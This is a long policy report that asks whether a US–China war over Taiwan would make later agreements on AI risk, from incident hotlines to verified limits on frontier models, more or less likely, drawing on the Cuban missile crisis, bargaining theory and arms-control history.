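# Would a war over Taiwan make US–China agreements on AI risk more likely afterwards?

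## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a thirteen-day confrontation in October 1962 between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within a year the two governments had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think a bad enough scare would likewise bring the United States and China to agree on the dangers of AI. A war over Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms, is an obvious candidate. The question is whether such a war would make agreements on AI risk more likely afterwards.

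No published study appears to address this exact question, so any answer has to be inferred from related evidence. That evidence includes theories of why rivals cooperate, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the US–Soviet agreements of 1963, the aftermath of other wars, statistical work on rivalry and arms control, accidents and near-misses (some of which led to new rules), the US–China talks on AI since 2024, and wargames of a Taiwan conflict. Most of it concerns nuclear weapons or conventional armies, and the US and China have not fought each other since they became the two leading AI powers.

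### The thesis and the doubt

One claim is that a frightening confrontation makes rivals more willing to agree on limits and safeguards. We call this the crisis-as-catalyst thesis. According to QOSHE's *Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI*, a newspaper column, the Cuban missile crisis took the world to the edge of nuclear war, and the major powers then made a concerted effort to step back, which led to the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, adds a mechanism: the crisis showed Washington and Moscow that their ordinary diplomatic messages moved too slowly for the atomic age, and it left them with a habit of using crisis lines. Washington and Beijing still lack that habit.

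Ruhl concludes that the two countries "can't afford to wait" for an AI equivalent of the missile crisis. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on Henry Kissinger's website, likewise urged the American and Chinese presidents to hold a summit while only two countries could train the most sophisticated models. *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China* (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is more worried and leaves open whether the two can find common cause without a new missile crisis. These writers want agreements without a crisis, but their use of the precedent assumes that the original crisis led to agreements.

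The 1962 Cuban missile crisis is a doubtful precedent because it stopped short of war. One American pilot died when a Soviet missile crew shot down his aircraft over Cuba, and both leaders then pulled back. The Geopolitics' *What the Cuban Missile Crisis Teaches Us About Preventing War*, which compares the crisis with the Taiwan Strait today, focuses on the avoidance of armed conflict. A Taiwan war that drew in the United States would kill people on both sides, and the two governments would have to account for those deaths when they entered any later talks.

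The two sides may also read the precedent differently. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one remark, but someone who sees arms control as a stage in the Soviet defeat will not treat 1963 as a reason to negotiate.

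Some confrontations have also stopped planned talks. The Strategist's *The importance of guardrails in US–China relations* describes how Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were due to discuss Cold War guardrails in 1960, but the summit collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. In 2023 the American secretary of state called off a trip to Beijing because of a Chinese balloon over the United States. If we count Cuba as evidence for the thesis, we also have to count these cases as evidence against it.

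### Why Taiwan, and what Washington has promised

The dispute dates from the Chinese Civil War. In 1949 the victorious Communists founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland, and the defeated Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan and kept the name Republic of China. The island was a dictatorship for most of the Cold War and became a democracy in the 1990s. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but regards it as a province and says it would prefer to absorb it peacefully. The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump in May 2026 that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict.

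The United States established diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979 and has since dealt with Taiwan unofficially. The Taiwan Relations Act, passed that year, commits it to helping Taiwan arm itself, but no treaty obliges it to fight. Under its long-standing policy of "strategic ambiguity", it leaves open whether it would do so. Swaine (2025), who wants to end that policy, thinks a direct American fight with China is likely while it remains in place. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that the United States would intervene against an invasion at 62%. McGuire and Ottinger (2025) lower that figure to 50% in *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*.

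The United States and China disagree even over the wording of American policy on Taiwan. Washington says it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, and Beijing wants it to say it "opposes" independence, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *美, 시진핑 '대만 독립 반대' 요구에도 기존 정책 유지* after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said after the visit that American policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). American arms sales to Taiwan are less settled. Washington approved about $11 billion of sales in 2026, but the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted just before the visit that a White House review was holding up a further package of more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Sacks and Stares, in *The Next Taiwan Crisis*, judge the risk of a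 US–China confrontation over the island to be the highest since the Eisenhower administration, which drew up plans for nuclear strikes on China.

China could use force in several ways:

- In a quarantine, coast guard and customs ships stop or inspect traffic to the island, and Beijing presents the operation as law enforcement in its own waters. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a mild version, in which China merely asserts a right to collect duties on Taiwan's imports and dares the United States to resist.
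- In a blockade, the navy and air force close the ports and airspace in order to force a surrender. International law generally treats this as an act of war. McGuire guesses that it would need six months to two years to work.
- In an invasion, troops land and try to take the island. McGuire's rule-of-thumb estimate is that China would need to put at least 300,000 of them ashore quickly, and the preparations would be visible weeks ahead.

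These can run into one another. A quarantine becomes something else once a ship refuses to stop and someone opens fire.

Taiwan also makes nearly all of the world's most sophisticated chips, as Ferguson notes. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, depend on those chips for computing power. A shooting war would probably destroy much of that production, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*.

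### A ladder of agreements

In this report, an AI risk agreement is any US–China commitment meant to reduce danger from AI. Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, names three such dangers in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*: terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or new pathogens, military systems that set off a conflict by accident, and a powerful system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Agreements range from a hotline to a cap on what companies may build. Most proposals fall into five levels, ordered roughly by how much each side must reveal or give up.

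1. *Alert line.* This is an incident channel, a direct line on which one government warns the other of a serious AI failure. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea, and an American officer who needs the Chinese military to know that nobody ordered what it is doing. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

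2. *Incident notification.* Here the two sides accept a duty to use the line and settle which events trigger it. Ruhl's model is the US–Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could cover major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The duty matters because a line alone may ring unanswered: Chinese officials ignored the existing ones during the balloon incident.

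3. *Human control over weapons decisions.* Biden and Xi declared in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan recalls that this one statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to be seen parting from it. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

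4. *Shared testing practice.* The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wants the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. *MAD problem*, a 2026 article on US–China cooperation, separates a modest form, in which both sides use common measures of dangerous behaviour and keep the results to themselves, from an ambitious one in which they share the results. The modest form exists because data that helps to monitor safety is hard to tell apart from data that helps to build better models.

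5. *Verified limits on frontier models.* Each side accepts a restriction on what it develops and lets the other check. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect that checking to run through the tracking of computing power. Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, is the hard part. Sullivan's comparison is with missiles, which an inspector can count, whereas nobody can count algorithms or read off everything that a given one can do.

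Governments can skip rungs. The United States and China now have the promise of an alert line and a spoken commitment on human control, but no known duty of notification, which is the rung in between. The commitment on human control is an odd third rung, because it is easy to make and outsiders can hardly check it. Some people who favour the lower rungs reject the top one. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, calls a grand bargain that ends the wider AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable".

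A war could make some levels of agreement more likely and others less likely, so "Would they cooperate?" is too broad a question to have one answer. For example, a war might make both governments keener to have an alert line but much less willing to let the other's inspectors visit a data centre.

### The counterfactual test

A post-crisis window is a period after a crisis or war when agreement is likelier than it would have been without it. For any one rung, and any fixed span of years, the war has opened a window only if

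P(agreement in those years, given the war) > P(agreement in those years, given no war).

People leave out the chance of an agreement without a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of shared testing practice in the early 2030s is 40% without a war and 25% after one. The two countries would still reach an agreement in a quarter of the worlds with a war. Commentators in those worlds would see an agreement follow the war and conclude that both sides had learned from it, even though the war had reduced the chance of an agreement by more than a third.

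The fact that an agreement followed a crisis does not show that the crisis opened a window for it, even in the original case of the Cuban missile crisis. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* reprints a 1960 speech in which John F. Kennedy, not yet president, spoke of test ban talks at Geneva. Some of what the US and Soviet governments signed in 1963 was therefore under negotiation before the US discovered the missiles in Cuba. Ruhl similarly concedes that nobody can rerun history without hotlines to see how much they helped.

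A war could also make an agreement more likely without one following. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found in them the idea that a disruptive technology can open a brief window for ambitious proposals, most of which still fail. Her main example is the early plans for international control of atomic energy.

The United States and China reached the bottom rung in peacetime, at least on paper, so the no-war baseline is well above zero. If a war then cut the channel and a ceasefire restored it, the restoration would look like post-war progress but would only return the two countries to where they stood in 2026. AI will also keep changing with or without a war. If an alarming accident in 2031 would have produced an agreement whether or not there was a war in 2029, that agreement should not be attributed to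 the war.

McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby and claims no expertise, gives the nearest thing to a direct estimate. He starts from a 10% chance of an AI or biological catastrophe by 2100. He assumes that 40% of that risk is reducible, that 75% of the reducible part depends on international coordination, and that 65% of the part that depends on coordination depends on the United States and China. Multiplying these gives about two percentage points of risk that depend on US–China cooperation. He also assumes that an invasion would cut the prospects of cooperation by 33%, which would add about 0.6 percentage points of catastrophic risk.

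He introduces the exercise with "let's make up some numbers", so the 33% deserves no more weight than a made-up number. He supports it by analogy with New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, on which cooperation ended during the war in Ukraine. The United States was not itself fighting in that war, and the example doesn't show what happens in the years after a war. A reader commented on the post that an invasion might make an AI deal more likely for a number of reasons, and asked for someone to work out the argument in detail.

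### Crisis, clash and war

Much of the confusion comes from treating three different events as one.

A crisis without combat is a confrontation in which both sides ready their forces and then step back with few or no deaths. Cuba in 1962 is the standard case. A limited clash involves deadly fighting that stays in one area and ends within days or a few months. McGuire's examples of such clashes between nuclear powers are the Chinese–Soviet border fighting of 1969, the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, and the border clashes between China and India. A long war involves sustained fighting with heavy losses. Swaine counts several major crises between the United States and the People's Republic of China since 1949, and one severe military conflict, in Korea.

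Supporters of the thesis cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, which belongs to the first type, while a war over Taiwan would belong to the second or third. The closest match to Cuba would be a quarantine that ended in a negotiated retreat, which would not be a war. Evidence from 1962 can therefore apply fairly directly to a standoff over Taiwan, less well to a short naval exchange, and hardly at all to a year of missile strikes.

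The question of a US–China war assumes that the two countries' forces have fired on each other. China could also attack Taiwan while the United States stays out. McGuire expects even that to damage cooperation on AI. But neither country would have killed the other's people, so the war in Ukraine would be a better guide than the Korean War.

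## Why a crisis might bring rivals to agree, and why a war might not

### Fear of nuclear war

People who have had a bad fright usually take fewer risks afterwards. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen, 2015) builds a theory of nuclear crises on that finding. Cohen argues that a government that has recently acquired nuclear weapons tries to use them to get its way, and that sooner or later this produces a crisis in which its leader expects nuclear war within hours or days. From then on, the leader avoids anything that might lead to another such crisis. Cohen thinks that only personal experience has this effect, not reading about other people's crises.

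His main cases are Nikita Khrushchev after Cuba, Mao Zedong after the border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, and Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, after a ten-month standoff with India in 2001–02. Mao was badly frightened. China's leaders left Beijing, city residents dug tunnels, and the country's missile forces went on their highest alert when a Soviet delegation flew in for talks, in case the flight was a trick. The two governments then agreed on ways to avoid further clashes, and China has not used force against the Soviet Union or Russia since.

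Pakistan is the most informative case for Taiwan because it had two confrontations with India in quick succession. The Kargil War of 1999 killed hundreds of Pakistani soldiers, but Musharraf said nothing afterwards to suggest that he had feared nuclear war, and within three years the two countries were close to fighting again. In late May 2002, he hardly slept and thought a nuclear war was imminent. Violence in Kashmir then fell, and secret talks may have come close to a settlement. If Cohen is right, fear of nuclear war changes a leader's behaviour, and heavy losses without that fear change little. But the evidence comes from only three cases, and Washington was also pressing Pakistan to restrain militants after the September 11 attacks. Cohen admits that the effects of fear and American pressure are hard to separate.

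The effect also depends on leaders believing they have some control over the danger. Cohen warns that leaders who expect foreign forces to overthrow their regime will feel they have none, and that this is when they would be most likely to use nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might be in that position if they thought defeat over Taiwan would end Communist Party rule. Experience can also make leaders bolder. In his later book, reviewed in NIICE's *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, Cohen argues that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous when leaders learn that nuclear assertion is safe. Leaders who had fought over Taiwan without anyone using a nuclear weapon could well draw that conclusion.

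Even if leaders became more cautious, they might not become more cautious about AI. People avoid situations that resemble the one that frightened them, so leaders who nearly stumbled into nuclear war over Taiwan would be careful about Taiwan. They would be careful about AI too if they believed it had helped cause the crisis. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, examined five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship, including the control of weapons, their spread to other countries and the stability of the arms race, and found more learning in some areas than in others. If learning was that uneven within one technology, we shouldn't assume it would carry over from nuclear weapons to AI.

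### Proposals that are ready when a shock comes

A crisis could also produce an agreement without changing anyone's attitude to risk. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues rise to the top of the US government's agenda. He separates the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists draft, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. These usually develop independently. When they come together, often after a disaster or a change of government, advocates have a brief opportunity, which Kingdon calls a policy window, to present a proposal they have had for years as the solution to the new problem. If they have no proposal ready, the window usually closes before they can draft one.

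On this account, the AI agreements with the best chance after a crisis are the ones people have already worked out. A duty to notify the other side of AI incidents is an obvious candidate. It has a Cold War precedent, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up the channel it would use.

However, advocates of other policies have proposals ready too. An American official who wanted tighter controls on chip exports, or faster adoption of military AI, could use the same window. The outcome would depend largely on how people described the problem. Describing it as a country's own AI systems acting without orders would support incident notification, while describing it as losing ships to the enemy's systems would support building better ones. Kingdon was also writing about a single government. A US–China agreement needs windows in both capitals at the same time, for compatible proposals,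 which seems to me much harder.

A lost war could bring new leaders or social unrest, and either might make an agreement more likely. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that the uncertainty they create can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### A stalemate that hurts

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, explains why warring parties start negotiating after refusing for years. Each has to believe that it is stuck in a painful stalemate, that it cannot escalate its way to victory, and that a negotiated way out is possible. A recent or approaching catastrophe makes this more likely but is not essential.

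El Salvador's civil war is one of his examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital but could not dislodge the government. The rebels learned that they could not set off a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. The United Nations mediator, Alvaro de Soto, thought this made serious negotiation possible for the first time.

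Some critics call the theory circular because it is easy to call a moment ripe once talks have followed. Zartman replies that researchers can look for independent evidence, such as casualty figures and leaders' statements about whether the war can go on. He concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive, and he treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for talks to begin. Görzig and Hofmann (2016), in *The Hurting Way Out*, add that the two conditions can interfere with each other. When one side makes a generous offer, some factions on the other side may want to accept it before the rest have suffered enough to agree.

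The main difficulty for AI is that the theory implies only that a stalemate over Taiwan would make the two sides ready to discuss Taiwan. They might still add AI to the agenda because it had made the war worse, or because it was an easy subject to start with. Zartman also thinks that agreements made only to escape pain tend to be unstable, and that negotiators must also offer the parties an attractive future. He cites the 1994 ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which disputed the territory, fought another war over it in 2020.

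### Worked example: one disaster, or a prisoner's dilemma

In Zartman's game-theoretic account, a hurting stalemate leads the parties to see their conflict as a game of chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the difference with invented numbers. Each government either holds back from some dangerous use of AI or presses ahead. The American payoff is listed first and the Chinese second, and higher is better.

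| What the two governments do | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| US holds back, China presses ahead | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| US presses ahead, China holds back | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both press ahead | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other presses ahead. So both press ahead and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Chicken differs only in the bottom row, where pressing ahead together leads to disaster. A government that expects the other to press ahead should therefore hold back, since it gets 1 that way rather than 0.

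This does not guarantee an agreement, since each government would still like the other to be the only one that holds back. With these numbers, a government prefers to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to press ahead. If the disaster were worse, at −6 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. A frightening crisis could lower the threshold by making the disaster look worse than leaders had thought.

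Suppose that the two countries have fought and expect to fight again. Holding back alone might mean losing the next war, so its value drops from 1 to, say, −1. If the value of a shared disaster stays at 0, pressing ahead is again better whatever the other side does, and we are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A war could plausibly lower the value of both outcomes, so whether we end up there depends on which is lower afterwards.

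The answer depends on the type of agreement. Neither government gains much by secretly ignoring an alert line, but either could gain a lot by secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that without effective verification states would face either a prisoner's dilemma or a "low-trust assurance game", in which each side would willingly comply if it could be sure that the other was complying. Fear alone can help governments agree on an alert line, but a limit on frontier models also needs a way to detect cheating.

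### Promises that nobody can enforce

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them, so why do states fight at all? One explanation, set out in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when this leads to war. A country that is getting stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court will stop it. The other country expects this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

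In a simple version of the model, a sufficiently patient government will fight now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Here Δ is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of the goods, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy 40%, the increase has to be more than about 67 points.

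Powell developed his model to explain wars, so applying it to AI agreements takes an extra step. AI could produce the kind of large, rapid shift in power that he has in mind. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to claim that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence. A limit on frontier models has a related weakness, because each government has to worry that the other will abandon the limit when doing so would give it a decisive lead.

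After a Taiwan war, both countries would be rebuilding their forces and replacing lost chip supplies, probably at different speeds. The balance of power would be unusually hard to predict, which would make promises less believable. But leaders who had just seen how much a war destroys might expect another to be more destructive (a higher d), which would leave more room for a bargain. So on Powell's model, a war need not make agreement harder. It would do so if it caused too little damage to deter another war and left the balance of power shifting quickly.

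The model also suggests that small agreements are easier to reach than large ones. Powell discusses a result from Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. The weaker state keeps making concessions and the two never fight, as long as no single concession suddenly makes the other much stronger. An alert line would barely affect who would win a war, but a cap on frontier models might affect it a great deal, especially if one side could break the cap secretly.

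### Grief, anger and blame

Suffering, which the theories of fear and stalemate treat as a reason to compromise, can also make rivals less willing to do so. Zartman accepts that pressure often worsens a party's image of its opponent, which helps the party justify holding out. Some parties see their own pain as a reason to fight harder. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, he writes, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, while Iran wanted the United States to show contrition and saw pressure as the opposite.

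Grief can have the same effect. The Organization for World Peace's *On Ripeness Theory The Recent Lack Of Ukrainian-Russian Peace Talks* quotes Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying that the elimination of his soldiers besieged in Mariupol would "put an end to any negotiations", and concludes that grief was keeping Ukraine from negotiating. One statement by a wartime leader is weak evidence, since he may have been trying to save the soldiers by threatening to end the talks. Still, the deaths of thousands of sailors would probably affect what American or Chinese leaders were willing to sign.

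In experiments that Cohen cites, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people avoid risks, while angry people accept them. The Cuban crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev but left them few deaths to avenge. A war over Taiwan would produce both fear and anger, and I don't know of a good way to predict which would be stronger.

Leaders also have to think about their own jobs. Powell describes a government that starts a war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. After a war, a leader could similarly turn down an AI agreement that would benefit the country. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but rivals at home would blame the leader for signing a deal with the enemy. A leader who could claim victory might be safer from that charge than one who had lost.

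Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that discussions of arms control tend to jump to technical questions about verification, although the two sides first have to be open to a deal. Anger and blame make that openness harder to reach, so they could block even an alert line, which needs almost no verification.

### Inspection and security

Even if both governments want limits on AI, each has to check that the other is complying, and checking can give away secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. The inspected country has to reveal enough for the other to catch it cheating, but not so much that the other could use the information to attack it or win an arms race. Sometimes the inspectors need to see more than the country can safely show, and then there is no deal, even though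 both sides would gain from one. In an appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

Their case of Iraq is especially relevant because it followed a war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors therefore had good reasons to visit the places where their findings could help someone kill him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed these visits even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

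A small example shows how fear of a new war can have this result. It simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, and the numbers are invented. The example measures inspection by its chance of catching a violation.

A government that cheats gains 6 points if nobody notices and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because the expected gain (40% of 6) then equals the expected loss (60% of 4).

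The maximum level of inspection a government can accept depends on how likely it thinks war is. The agreement is worth 8 points to each government. Under complete inspection, with a 100% chance of detection, the inspected side would lose 100 points from leaked secrets if there were a war. Partial inspection would leak proportionally less. If a government puts the chance of war at 10%, complete inspection has an expected loss of 10 points, which is more than the agreement is worth. The government can therefore accept inspection only up to the 80% level, where the expected loss is 8 points.

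| Situation | Minimum inspection | Maximum inspection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of war | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 20% chance of war | 60% | 40% | No |
| 20% chance of war, and the deal is worth 16 points | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 20% chance of war, and inspection leaks half as much | 60% | 80% | Yes |

The range disappears once the estimated chance of war passes about 13%, so a fairly small increase in fear is enough to eliminate it. The temptation to cheat might also grow after a war, because a secret lead in AI would be more valuable. If the gain from undetected cheating rose from 6 points to 12, the minimum would go up to 75%.

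The third row shows how a crisis could help bring about an agreement. If the war convinced both governments that uncontrolled AI was twice as dangerous as they had thought, they might value the agreement enough to accept the leaks. But their fear of AI would have to grow at least as fast as their fear of each other.

The fourth row roughly describes how the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

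Comparable tools for AI are not ready. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as neutron readings, but that nobody has an equivalent way to detect whether an AI system will do something harmful. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be more dangerous when a state is secretive and when a technology resembles civilian ones. Both conditions apply to China's AI industry. Civilian uses cause a further problem because governments do not want to limit them, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*.

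Baker is more hopeful. He thinks secrecy would be manageable if researchers first developed ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, and governments set up a limited inspection system they could later expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But this is a reason to do the work in peacetime, since a government that had just been at war would be reluctant even to tell its enemy where its data centres were.

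Some agreements don't need inspections because each side can check the other's compliance from outside. In the 1920s the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily find out who was building one. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed inspection in 1932 partly because it would show how low some British stocks of war material had fallen. After a long war over Taiwan, both sides would probably have depleted stocks to hide.

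### What to expect after a crisis, a clash or a long war

These arguments lead to different predictions for the three kinds of event. They also suggest what we should find in the historical record if they are right.

| Event | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis without combat | If leaders feared nuclear war, agreement on the lower rungs becomes more likely within a year or two, mostly on proposals that already existed. Verified limits remain about as hard as before. | Such crises usually end talks, or the agreements that follow were already on their way. |
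| Limited clash | The result depends on fear more than on deaths. If leaders thought nuclear war was close, they agree on ways to avoid another clash. If they did not, they soon have another confrontation. | Agreements follow clashes just as often when nobody feared nuclear war. |
| Long war | Anger and distrust delay even simple agreements. The first ones concern the fighting itself or things that each side can check from outside. Limits that need inspectors become less likely for years, unless new leaders take over or one side is so badly beaten that it has to accept them. | Rivals let each other's inspectors in soon after a long war that neither side had clearly lost. |

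After its defeat in the First World War, Germany had to accept inspectors, and even the French admitted that the inspections worked. But Germany had no nuclear weapons, which would have allowed it to refuse.

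## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the agreements of 1963

The hotline and the partial test ban are the main evidence for the thesis that crises lead to agreements. Letters, telegrams and meeting notes survive from both governments, so we can check what each side had offered before October 1962, what it offered afterwards, and when it changed its position.

### From the missiles to the signatures

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no fast way to reach each other during the crisis. In a letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev credited him with "some understanding of the situation" and offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October. The embassy's telegram to Washington is marked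 7 p.m., and the full text took hours more to arrive. According to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), Washington needed more than 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's messages.

The next evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, called the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his office. Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, records telling him that the Americans had learned in the previous two hours that their planes had been fired on over Cuba and that one had been shot down and its pilot killed. He offered a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba once the Soviet missiles had verifiably gone, and a secret one that it would also remove its own Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the offer on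 Turkey had to stay secret because the public and the NATO allies would have seen it as a concession to blackmail. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls that offer a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters at some future time.

Khrushchev wanted the American promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in writing. Robert Kennedy returned Khrushchev's letter and asked to discuss the subject only in confidential conversation, according to a University of Maryland document summary. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported to Moscow on 30 October that the Americans stood by the understanding, provided nobody mentioned a connection with Cuba. The United States removed the missiles in April 1963, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a short account by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The secrecy protected President Kennedy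 better than Khrushchev, who appeared to have simply backed down. Khrushchev's colleagues held this against him when they removed him from power in 1964.

Khrushchev and Kennedy wrote to each other about arms control as soon as the danger had passed. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which condenses the American diplomatic record on the test ban, quotes Khrushchev as wanting to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and Kennedy as replying that "real progress" might now be possible. The two sides then spent the winter arguing about inspectors.

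The two sides were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union had refused any inspections since late 1961. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept a few each year, and said he was taking up an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, denied making that offer. He said he had mentioned eight to ten in informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that by March the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets would not go above three. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev didn't move.

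*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes a line from Khrushchev's memoirs that helps explain why. Inspectors, he wrote, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the information that would prove compliance would also help an enemy.

Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, continued to discuss a test ban in secret messages that spring. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines how Cousins, an American magazine editor, contributed to the breakthrough as an unofficial go-between. In a June speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for lower tensions and a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the three governments soon agreed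 to meet in Moscow.

American and Soviet diplomats signed the first agreement, which set up a hotline, in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), commits each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link consisted of telegraph circuits, one by transatlantic cable and one by radio, rather than a telephone line, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. According to FAS, the United States thought the two sides should generally keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

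The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban. The negotiators turned to an American and British draft from August 1962, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Soviets objected to two clauses. One allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and the other let a country withdraw if someone else's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first in return for the second. The three governments initialled the text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, 21 days after the talks opened. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an account based on interviews with American diplomats, attributes that speed to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

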